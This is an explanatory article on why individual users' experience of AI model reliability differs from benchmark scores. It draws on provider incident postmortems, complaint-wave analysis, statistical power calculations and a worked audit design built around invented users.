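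Vafa and colleagues also prove that for almost any pair of models in which one is at least as good on every question, some choice of tasks reverses their ranking. Suppose model A correctly answers every question that model B does, but A fails at least one question and B passes at least one. A user who gives A only a question it fails and B only a question it passes will get 0% from A and 100% from B. The proof allows the user to choose the worst possible tasks, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

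To see whether a reversal happens in practice, the researchers scored eight models on how well their answers would match people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, and worst for one who requires 99% confidence. This example is less well supported than the general idea of a reversal, because the gap in the second case was small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model), the expectations came from the trained program instead of directly from people, and all eight models are now old.

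A small additional test suggests that language models are harder to predict than people. On chemistry and logic questions, participants who had seen one answer were better at judging whether a person would get another question right than whether a model would. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't, which may explain the difference.

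### When people expect AI to struggle where they would

Part of this expectation comes from treating AI like a person. A person who fails an easy sum probably can't do a hard one, so the failure is strong evidence of low ability. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI the same way. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong.

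ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the questions right, and did about equally well whether people found them easy or hard. But people predicted a success rate of around 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest.

Participants also learned whether ChatGPT had answered a particular question correctly. Their expectations fell by an estimated 5 percentage points more when it failed a typical question that humans find easy than when it failed a typical hard one. When it succeeded, a hard question raised expectations about 13 points more than an easy one. Judging ChatGPT by what humans find difficult may therefore do more to make users overconfident after an impressive answer than to put them off after a silly mistake.

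Experience didn't fully correct the problem. In another experiment, people made 60 choices between a human and an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. The human was right on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks, but 34% of people ended up using it for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner. 15% did when the researchers presented it as a black box.

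Over ten tasks of each kind, the best policy would average 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for everything and 10.1 for using the human for everything. In this setting, a user who rejected the AI completely because it failed at easy tasks would lose many more successes than one who trusted it with everything.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested reactions to a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. One group saw answers close to the subject of the question, as if someone had asked which car seat to buy and been told where to install it. The other saw answers that were just as useless but less related to the question, as if the reply had been about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles. Only 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively,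 went on to use it.

Dreyfuss and Raux see the lower figures as a mistake because the chatbot was accurate overall. But parents who had been shown only failures could hardly have known that. A strange error should worry a user more than an ordinary one only if strange errors better predict other failures in that model, which an investigator can check.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, and the difference wasn't significant. Easy errors did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more. They also lowered bids among people who saw five errors and rarely read or watched anything about AI. The researchers found this pattern in bids while exploring the data, so it needs a separate test. People who know that AI can be good at hard things and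 bad at easy ones may be less surprised by an easy failure.

### Users who have not seen a mistake

All these users had seen errors, but many real users have seen few or none. Research on decisions from experience suggests that those users will often overestimate a model's reliability. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev had people choose between gambles. Some read the possible payoffs and their probabilities, while others learned by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes one at a time. People who read descriptions tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who learned from experience tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

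One reason is that people usually stop after a small sample, and most small samples contain too few rare events. If a model makes a serious error in 2% of its answers, about two-thirds of users will see no serious errors in their first 20 answers and will probably underestimate the danger. People in the gambling experiment also gave more weight to recent outcomes, so users may forget an old error after a run of good answers.

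This may explain why someone who has read about lawyers citing made-up cases is more worried about invented sources than a daily user who has never come across one. The first person has learned about a rare event from a description and the second from experience. But news stories don't give probabilities, so the comparison with gambles is loose.

The same person can underweight a model's rare errors and later become averse to the model after seeing one. Tom's trust may grow through months of good answers and collapse when the model books him into a hotel in the wrong city, although its failure rate never changed. Too much trust is more likely to correct itself, because Tom will keep using the model and may run into more errors. If he gives up on it, he collects no more evidence and may never find out that he was too harsh.

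An investigator can test both kinds of misjudgement by choosing tasks based on what the user has concluded. Mara's set would be 30 tasks of a kind she stopped giving the model after it made a mistake. If the model gets all 30 right, its failure rate on that kind of task is probably below 10%, and she has generalised too far. Tom's set would be 30 tasks of a kind he gives the model because he once saw it do something harder. An expert should grade both sets, since Tom has never checked such answers and Mara expects the model's answers to be wrong.

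## Check whether the service changed, and what complaints show

A benchmark score describes a service on the day it was tested. If the provider changes something afterwards, users can see more failures even though the score was accurate for the service the testers measured. In the earlier example, the publisher tested the developer interface in March, and Mara used her firm's app in October. The service around the model could have changed a good deal in those seven months while the model kept the same name.

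A provider can change the service without retraining the model. It can change the standing instructions, the routing, how long the model reasons before answering, and how much of a conversation the model can still use.

These settings can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship, on puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's own testing software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old moves, as ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex do.

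OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and the benchmark's designers chose plain software to make comparisons between models fairer. Each score is right for its own set-up, so someone who used Sol in Codex could have found it much better than the official score suggested.

Providers also deliberately change a model's behaviour without changing its name. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that Sol would become more reliable with facts and give more focused answers. According to The Decoder, a news site, the update applied to ChatGPT but not to Codex or ChatGPT Work, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" behaved differently depending on where people used it. In OpenAI's tests on finance, medicine and law, the updated Sol gave 68% fewer responses containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did. That comparison is with an older model, so it doesn't show how much the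 update changed Sol.

An earlier change to Sol is harder to interpret. Willison (2026) quotes a 12 July statement in which OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board" and use less of subscribers' allowances. Sottiaux promised to quantify the effect later but didn't mention the reasoning setting. Less reasoning would reduce usage, but so might technical improvements that don't affect the answers. A user who noticed worse answers that week would have had reason to suspect the changes, but no proof that they were the cause.

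### Faults that Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went to the wrong servers.

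About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The second fault, which began on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that should hardly ever appear. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The third involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next words. A compiler bug sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong candidates, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

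The effects depended on where people bought the service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults didn't affect either company's customers. A tester on Google's cloud and a programmer using Claude Code could therefore have given opposite but accurate reports about Sonnet 4.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault mid-task may not change the final result. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. Each fault had different symptoms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with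 the load change made that day. On 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic marked the problem resolved in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

It happened again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes.

| Change in Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, slightly worse in Anthropic's own tests |
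| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding-quality evaluation |

None of these changes affected the developer interface, so a benchmark score obtained through it would have stayed correct while Claude Code got worse. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" although the models themselves were not to blame. Someone defending the score has much more reason to care about that distinction than a programmer whose agent keeps forgetting what it was doing.

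Anthropic's tests had missed these problems too. Several weeks of testing showed no measurable loss from the instruction to be brief, and the 3% drop appeared only when engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The deletion bug occurred only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but it chose to lower the default reasoning effort, accepting slightly worse answers in exchange for speed, and told users so in the app. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. An investigator should therefore ask Mara which settings she uses before looking for a fault.

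OpenAI has also confirmed problems, but in less detail. After complaints about GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had fixed buggy routing between models, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, Sottiaux wrote that the Codex team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance by GPT-5.5. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that no formal account followed, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many users those issues affected.

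### Complaint waves without a clear cause

OpenAI investigated another wave of complaints and came to a different conclusion. In autumn 2025, more and more people said that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which a dedicated group of engineers tested one hypothesis after another. All OpenAI employees switched to the set-up customers used, and the team examined more than 100 user reports a day.

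They found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. Older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of two months of prompt changes showed no harm.

People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions were so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and accuracy fell as these summaries accumulated. Users were connecting more outside tools too. Someone who gave Codex longer jobs in October than in August could have seen a real rise in failures even if the service had not changed. An investigator can separate the two explanations by rerunning some of the August jobs.

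The cause of a wave of complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 has not been established. The Chinese news article *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (快科技, 2026) reports that praise for the model turned to complaints within days of its release. Chinese-language users seemed to be worst affected, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The article suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible causes. It treats an app update on 15 September, which some users said helped, as the start of a fix, but quotes no explanation from OpenAI.

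The article also recommends a web page for checking which model is answering. The user gives the model three challenges from the page and pastes in its answers. The check relies on a model's "random" numbers, which tend to follow a pattern typical of that model. A reliable test of this kind could reveal a substitution, but it would need a known false alarm rate. If 1,000 people with the genuine model tried a test that was wrong 5% of the time, about 50 of them would get apparent proof that OpenAI had cheated them, and they would be the most likely to post their results.

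Gemini users were complaining as well. In November 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported a poll by the technology site Android Authority on whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of the more than 1,200 readers who voted, over 60% said it had, just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% weren't sure and 5.6% didn't use it. The article gives no cause and no response from Google.

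With a random sample of 1,200 people, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But these readers chose to vote, and a person annoyed with Gemini has more reason to. Suppose that 20% of all readers thought it had got worse and were six times as likely as the others to take part. They would cast 60% of the votes:

0.2 × 6 / (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) = 60%

The poll could also understate disappointment, if the most disappointed users had already quit Gemini and stopped reading about it. A larger poll of the same kind wouldn't reduce this bias, because the extra voters would also be self-selected.

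The poll also couldn't show whether Gemini had got worse or its competitors had improved. One commenter said that Gemini was last "good and competitive" in December 2025 and compared it unfavourably with Claude Code, but a model can stop being competitive without changing. Another thought that its answers had become much less comprehensive and inferred that Google was using less computing power, though users can see that answers are shorter but not what caused the change.

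### Failures without the number of uses

Complaints supply a count of failures without the number of uses, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The number of complaints depends on how much people use the service, how often it fails, and how many of the failures they report:

complaints = tasks × failure rate × share of failures reported

The table uses invented figures to show three ways in which complaints could double.

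| | Tasks in a week | Failure rate | Failures reported | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| More use | 2,000,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Worse service | 1,000,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| More posting | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 in 500 | 100 |

All three can happen together. Codex was gaining users during the 2025 wave, and those users were working with it more often. A popular post can also raise the share of failures that people report, because readers who would have ignored a bad answer see it as part of a pattern and report it.

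People who post complaints differ from other users because they have usually had a recent failure, noticed it, and cared enough to write about it. Even when the service hasn't changed, a forum will also collect people with unusually high failure rates. A lack of complaints is hard to interpret too, since many failures go unnoticed.

Bayes' rule can show how far a wave of complaints should change an investigator's mind. In this illustration, the service really gets worse in 10% of months. Complaint waves occur in 90% of those months, but also in 40% of normal months. Out of 100 months, 10 are bad and 9 of them have a wave, while 90 are normal and 36 of them have a wave. The probability that a wave reflects a real decline is

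9 / (9 + 36) = 20%

A wave of complaints doubles the probability of a real decline from 10% to 20%, but a normal month is still four times as likely as a decline. If there is no wave, the probability of a decline falls to 1 in 55, or about 2%.

All three inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first, the share of bad months. If 30% of months were bad, the same wave of complaints would imply a 49% chance of a real decline. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed enough problems that it would be unwise to dismiss complaints. But their published accounts don't give a base rate, because providers presumably investigate some waves more thoroughly than others and don't publish everything they find.

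Specific complaints are better evidence of a decline than general ones. People say that a model has become "dumber" whether or not it has, but Thai characters in an English answer are hard to explain without a fault. If people reported a symptom like that in 50% of months when the model had declined and 1% of normal months, a report of it would raise the probability of a real decline from 10% to 85%. OpenAI traced the complaints about switching languages to a particular bug, and Anthropic credited users' specific, reproducible examples with helping it find and fix the problems in Claude Code.

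### How large a test has to be

Researchers began testing for such changes soon after ChatGPT appeared. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of OpenAI's models from different months and reported large changes on some tasks. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more continuously, recording its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily or monthly.

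A model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability, so such results may not mean that the model has declined. Suppose a test asks whether each of 100 numbers is prime, and all of them are. A model that can't identify primes and always answers "prime" scores 100%. If an update makes it always answer "not prime", it scores 0%, though its ability to identify primes hasn't changed. Similarly, a model that starts adding an explanation to its code may fail an automatic check that accepts only code. Such a change can still cause real failures for users whose software depended on the old format. An investigator should read some of the newly failed answers before deciding what has gone wrong.

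The test also has to be large enough. Its power is the chance that it will detect a change of a given size if the change is real. Testers often aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when there isn't one. If the old version passes a share p₁ of tasks and the new version passes p₂, then

tasks per version = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 90% to 88%, this gives

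7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800 tasks per version

| Fall in success rate | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 90% to 85% | About 700 |
| 90% to 88% | About 3,800 |
| 90% to 89% | Nearly 15,000 |

A benchmark of 500 tasks would detect the two-point fall only about 17% of the time, so a provider could run it before and after a harmful change and honestly report no significant difference. At 20 questions a week, Mara would need nearly four years with each version to detect the same fall, but she could detect a ten-point fall in ten weeks with each.

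The calculation assumes different tasks for each version. If testers give both versions the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks cancels out and only those with different results matter. The number needed is then roughly

tasks = 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

where d is the share of tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Suppose the new version fails 4% of tasks that the old one passed and passes 2% that the old one failed. The success rate has fallen by two points and d is 6%, so about 1,200 tasks are enough.

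Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by less when a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. If each version's results vary at random, with the same chance of success on every task, the two versions will disagree on about 19.6% of tasks, and the test will need about 3,800 tasks, as it does without pairing.

A paired test also needs results from the old version, which most users can no longer reach after an update, so somebody has to run the tasks before the change, through the same app and with the same settings. In March 2026, a daily test of Claude through the developer interface would not have detected the problems that Claude Code users were rightly complaining about. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A provider that tests an unchanged service every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time has a 93% chance of at least one in a year.

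### A fault in one request in a hundred

Some faults hardly change the average at all. Suppose a service succeeds on 95% of requests until a fault affects 1% of them, and half of the affected requests fail. The overall success rate becomes

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 50% = 94.55%

That is a fall of less than half a point, and detecting it with separate sets of tasks would take about 38,000 tasks per version.

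Suppose 10,000 people each send 100 requests that week. If the fault affects requests at random, the average user has 5.45 failures instead of 5, and hardly anyone can tell. But if sticky routing sends every request from the same 100 people to a broken server, each of them will have about 50 failures instead of 5, while the other 9,900 see no change. The provider's average is the same in both cases. The 2025 misrouting fell between these extremes.

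To find such a fault, a provider has to look for groups of users who suddenly see more failures. Similarly, the Codex team checked whether users on particular hardware or software versions were more likely to stop using the product. It also added a way to trace a complaint to the machine that produced the answer.

If Mara suspects a fault like this, she can note the time and the app version and send the failed request again in a new chat. If it works there, the new chat may have avoided a faulty server, or the model may simply be erratic, so she should try several requests in both the old chat and new ones. To test for a decline since the summer, she can rerun old requests from her chat history, picked at random and including some that failed at the time. If she reruns only her past successes, a model that fails 10% of the time at random will fail about one in ten of them and seem to have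 got worse even though it hasn't changed.

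## Measure reliability so that both sides can accept the result

If the earlier checks leave part of a disagreement unexplained, an investigator can measure the failure rate on the user's own requests. Both sides should agree on the method before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, the side that dislikes the result can object to the tasks, the grading or the version of the service.

An audit of Mara's complaint could go like this:

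1. Agree on the claim. Mara and whoever defends the score write down its six parts, the failure rate that would settle the argument, and the number of requests to test.
2. Draw the requests at random from her chat history, say 200 from the past three months. Questions she has forgotten must have the same chance of selection as those she complained about.
3. Rerun them on the current service within a few days, in the app she uses and with her settings.
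4. Remove anything that shows where an answer came from, and mix in some answers by a colleague. Mara and an independent tax expert then grade everything separately.
5. Estimate the graders' errors by including some answers whose correctness is certain, and correct the failure rates with each grader's hit and false alarm rates.
6. Run some of the requests several times to see whether the same ones keep failing, which also gives pass^k.
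7. Report the failure rate at each level of severity, with an interval, by Mara's grades and by the expert's.

Conversations are hard to rerun because Mara's second message replied to an answer that the model may not give again. The investigator can keep an old conversation up to one of Mara's messages, chosen at random, and have the model write only the next answer. This tests single answers in realistic situations, but Mara's claim is about whole conversations, so she would have to have at least some of them again.

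The answers the model originally gave her are also worth grading, since the reruns measure only what she can expect now, not what she experienced. The expert should judge each answer by the tax rules in force on the day the model gave it.

Here is one possible result for the 200 reruns, by the expert's grades:

| Failures at least this severe | Answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax due is wrong | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
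| Mara must correct something before using it | 46 | 23% | 17.7% to 29.3% |
| Any fault, including clumsy wording | 62 | 31% | 25.0% to 37.7% |

Mara claimed that more than one question in ten ends in a wrong answer about the tax. The whole interval for that kind of failure is above 10%, so this result would support her. With 8 such failures, the interval would be 2.0% to 7.7% and she would be wrong. With 20, it would be 6.6% to 14.9%, and the two sides would need more data. The intervals allow only for chance, not for the possibility that the expert misread a rule or that the three months covered an unusually busy tax season.

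The two sides may also want to combine the result with what they believed before. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this by calculating with a range of starting beliefs and reporting the range of results. Suppose the publisher starts with an estimated failure rate of 5%, weighted as if it came from 100 tasks, and Mara starts with 20%, weighted as if it came from 10. After the model fails 30 of 200 tasks, the publisher's estimate is 35/300, or 11.7%, and Mara's is 32/210, or 15.2%. Their estimates started 15 points apart and are now less than 4 points apart.

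### A criterion for severe failures

Zhao proposes a criterion for an invented customer-support service, which answers questions about bills but can't change anyone's account. The unit of measurement is one conversation about a billing dispute. It ends when the service answers or recommends passing the case on, when the customer gives up, or at a set limit. Severe failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details and falsely reporting that a dispute is settled. The company should accept the service only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe failures is below 2.5%.

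If a test of n independent conversations finds no severe failures, the bound comes from the same equation as the limit for Tom's 20 emails, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Setting p to 2.5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.975) = 118.3

The company therefore needs 119 conversations without a single severe failure. It can allow a few failures if it tests more conversations.

| Severe failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a service with a true rate of 1% passes |
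|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
| 3 | 308 | 63% |

The shortest test takes the least work, but a service that is comfortably good enough often fails it. The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 119 conversations but extends the test to 188 after seeing one failure, a service with a true failure rate of 2.5% has a 7.5% chance of passing at one point or the other, instead of 5%.

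In Zhao's example, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the service doesn't meet the criterion. That doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2.5%. To show that, a customer would need a lower bound above 2.5%. The same problem could arise with Tom's claim that fewer than one in fifty of his plans and emails go wrong in a way that costs him anything. If an expert audited 150 of them and found two costly mistakes, the rate would be 1.3% but the upper bound would be 4.1%, so the audit would neither confirm nor refute his claim.

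The 2.5% is an example, not a recommended standard. A company that handles refunds might choose a much stricter standard than one that answers questions about opening hours.

### Zhao's research programme

The criterion is easy to state, but someone has to supply everything that goes into it. Zhao divides this work into six workstreams.

| Workstream | What an investigator has to work out for the billing service |
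|---|---|
| Claim and unit | When a conversation starts and ends, and whether passing a case to a person counts as success |
| Task mix | How often each kind of dispute occurs, and when that has changed |
| Failures and graders | How severe each failure is, and how often experts, rules or models misjudge it |
| Variation within a task | How customers word the same question, and how often the service fails on each wording |
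| Dependence | How earlier messages, a shared customer or a shared fault link one failure to another |
| Inference and reassessment | What failure rate the evidence supports, and which changes call for a new test |

The result is a dated record of the claim, the evidence and the decision, with a date for review. A new model, customer group or grading guide would trigger an earlier review.

As Zhao acknowledges, nobody has validated the whole programme on a language model, although engineers have used several of its methods on conventional software for decades. Zhao suggests comparing the predictions with later failures in real use. Researchers could also run simulations with known failure rates and count how often the intervals contain the true rate.

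Sometimes the data will fit several very different failure rates, for example because a user group is small or all the graders share a bias. In that case, Zhao advises reporting a cautious bound or saying that the evidence doesn't support the claim. The programme covers chat services but not agents like Priya's. An agent can produce the right final result and still delete a file along the way, so an investigator would have to examine its actions as well.

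### Testing risky requests more often

A random sample is inefficient if severe failures are rare and mostly come from one kind of request. Suppose one in ten of Mara's questions involves more than one country, and the model makes a severe error on 5% of those and on 0.1% of the rest. Her rate of severe failures is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%

A random sample of 200 questions would contain about one severe error on average, which is too few to learn much from. If the investigator instead tests 100 questions of each kind, the sample would contain about five. Five errors in 200 questions is a rate of 2.5%, four times Mara's actual rate, so the investigator calculates the error rate for each kind separately and weights the two rates by her mix of questions, as in the formula above. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 460 questions drawn at random.

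The drawback is that an error on an ordinary question now has a large weight. A single severe error among the 100 ordinary questions would add 0.9 points to the estimate and more than double it. Zhao recommends watching for such extreme weights. The investigator should also draw the questions within each kind at random.

### Many requests from few people

The figure of 119 applies to independent conversations. Suppose the claim is about accountants in general, and 30 accountants supply ten requests each. Some of them ask harder questions than others, so their failures will cluster, and the 300 results contain less information than 300 requests from 300 people. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

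design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of requests per user and r is the correlation between results from the same user, which is 0 if users don't differ and 1 if each user's requests either all fail or all succeed. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 requests carry as much information as about 158 independent ones. To meet Zhao's criterion, the company would need about 226 conversations (119 × 1.9) with no severe failures.

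With a correlation of only 0.1, failures can still be concentrated in a small share of users. In the earlier beta-binomial example, the correlation was 0.09, and a tenth of the users had 42% of the failures.

Collecting more requests from the same people soon adds little information. With 100 requests from each of the 30 accountants, the design effect is 10.9, so the 3,000 requests give about as much information as 275 independent ones, such as one request from each of 275 accountants.

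If the claim is only about Mara, differences between users don't matter, but the formula also applies to repeated runs. Running 40 of her questions five times each gives 200 results. A model that fails a question once will often fail it again, so if r is 0.6, those results provide only as much information as 59 independent questions. Repeats show whether the model is erratic, but they add much less information than new questions would.

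### One disagreement worked through

Sam, another invented user, is a paralegal who uses a model to summarise documents and draft contract clauses. The model failed 5% of the tasks on a benchmark, but Sam reports that it failed 8 of 40 tasks, or 20%. If the true failure rate on Sam's tasks were 5% and Sam judged every answer correctly, the chance of eight or more failures would be less than one in a thousand, so luck alone is a poor explanation.

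The task mix accounts for some of the gap. On the benchmark, the model failed 3% of summaries and 12% of clauses, and 78% of the tasks were summaries:

0.78 × 3% + 0.22 × 12% = 5.0%

Summaries make up only 40% of Sam's work:

0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.4%

Sam's firm is also stricter than the answer key, because it rejects accurate text that doesn't follow the house style. An expert regrades a sample by the firm's standard and finds that it adds five percentage points to the failure rate, for a total of 13.4%.

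Sam also makes mistakes in judging the answers. In a test with known errors, Sam rejected 70% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. Sam should therefore report a failure rate of

0.134 × 0.7 + 0.866 × 0.05 = 13.7%

This is nearly the same as 13.4%, because the errors Sam misses and the good answers Sam rejects almost cancel out. A user with an apparent failure rate of 13.7% would report eight or more failures in 40 tasks about 17% of the time, so chance could explain the remaining 6.3 points.

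Luck may not be the whole explanation, since Sam's contracts could also be harder than the benchmark's. The 95% interval for 8 in 40 is 10.5% to 34.8%, and correcting for Sam's hits and false alarms widens it to about 8% to 46%. If luck played no part, Sam's count would imply a true rate of 23%. An investigator would need about 110 correctly graded tasks to have a good chance of telling 23% from 13.4%.

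How much of the 15-point gap comes from Sam's own misjudgement depends on the order of the steps. Sam's grading errors add 0.31 points if they are applied last, but 3.25 points if they are applied first, which raises the benchmark's 5% to 8.25%.

| Percentage points due to | Mix, then standard, then grading errors | Grading errors, then mix, then standard |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | 3.40 | 2.21 |
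| Stricter standard | 5.00 | 3.25 |
| Sam's grading errors | 0.31 | 3.25 |
| Unexplained, possibly chance | 6.29 | 6.29 |

Both columns add up to 15, and neither is more correct. Sam's false alarms far outnumber the missed errors when few answers are wrong, but the two nearly balance when more are wrong. Averaging over all six possible orders would give Sam's errors 1.8 points, but this is only a convention. Reporting the estimated failure rate itself is more useful. By the firm's standard, the model fails on about 13% of Sam's tasks, so the benchmark understates the rate and Sam probably overstates it.

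The same steps work for a user who rates the model as more reliable than its score suggests. Suppose Tom reports no failures in 40 tasks. If 95% of his tasks are of the kind that fails 3% of the time, his expected failure rate is 3.45%. He doesn't mind small slips, which lowers the rate by one percentage point to 2.45%. He notices only one bad answer in ten and never rejects a good one, so his apparent failure rate should be about 0.25%. At that rate, he would report no failures in 40 tasks 91% of the time.

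But Tom's perfect record is very weak evidence that the model is good. Even if a quarter of the answers he received were wrong, he would still have a 36% chance of reporting no failures. Sam's reports are enough to narrow down the failure rate, but another grader needs to check Tom's answers.

### Diaries, buttons and votes

An audit takes days of work, so people usually rely on something quicker. The closest alternative is a diary in which the user writes down each task and whether the answer was usable. This records the successes that users would otherwise forget. The entries still depend on the user's judgement, and a busy person may skip the answers that were fine. An investigator can also sample tasks from the diary later.

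Users can report failures to a chatbot's provider by clicking the thumbs-down button under an answer. The provider knows how many answers it served, so it can calculate a rate from these clicks, which it couldn't do from complaints on a forum. But this rate measures how often people notice a problem and bother to click. If 5% of answers are wrong, users notice 40% of those, and they mark 2% of the ones they notice, the provider sees a rate of 0.04%. To estimate a failure rate from these clicks, an investigator would have to model which failures people notice and report.

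Voting sites such as Chatbot Arena show two models' answers to a visitor's own prompt, and the visitor votes without knowing which model wrote each one. These votes reflect people's own tasks and standards, which most benchmarks don't, but they show only which answer people prefer. If visitors choose model A over model B 60% of the time, both models may nearly always be right, or both may usually be wrong. A visitor who doesn't check the facts may also vote for the clearer of two wrong answers.

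### Questionnaires about perceived reliability

A questionnaire can show what bothers a user about a model. The ten-item scale by Müller and colleagues covers five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, whether errors are deceptive, and whether the model improves when the user corrects it. Each topic has one favourable and one unfavourable statement, which users rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a topic is

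score = (rating of the favourable statement − rating of the unfavourable one) / 4

Someone who agrees that the answers were factually reliable (+1) and disagrees that the model often made things up (−1) scores 0.5, while someone who agrees with both statements scores 0. The researchers also add the two ratings and divide by four. A result far from zero suggests that the person was unsure or misread a statement. The overall score is the average of the five topic scores and runs from −1 to +1.

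In the study, each of the 193 participants spent 15 minutes with each of two chatbots and then filled in the questionnaire, which took about four minutes. They had to ask at least three questions whose answers they knew or could check, and at least three trick questions, such as one about a person who doesn't exist. The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for whether errors were deceptive. The participants were therefore more bothered by how hard the answers were to verify than by how often they were wrong. The trick questions probably lowered all the scores, so the averages don't show how people rate chatbots in everyday use.

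The scale can't replace an audit, because people can't report errors they don't notice. Müller and colleagues point out that a model that makes confident, undetectable mistakes would score high. But if an audit found few errors and Mara still distrusted the model, a low score for sources would help explain why. Better citations might then help her more than a more accurate model would.

### Tests on prompts that users flagged

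AI companies have a huge supply of real requests, which outside testers lack. OpenAI reports tests on some of them in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and had newer models answer them. Astra made factual errors substantially less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated the error the user had flagged significantly less often. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of test, Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors much less often.

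OpenAI warns that error rates in this test should be much higher than in ordinary use. For example, suppose a model answers 100,000 prompts, 95% of them easy and 5% hard. It fails 1% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones, which makes 950 + 2,000 = 2,950 failures, or about 3% of all prompts. Users flag a random tenth of these failures. Hard prompts make up 68% of the flagged prompts, compared with 5% of all prompts. If the same model answers the flagged prompts again, it will fail about 27% of them.

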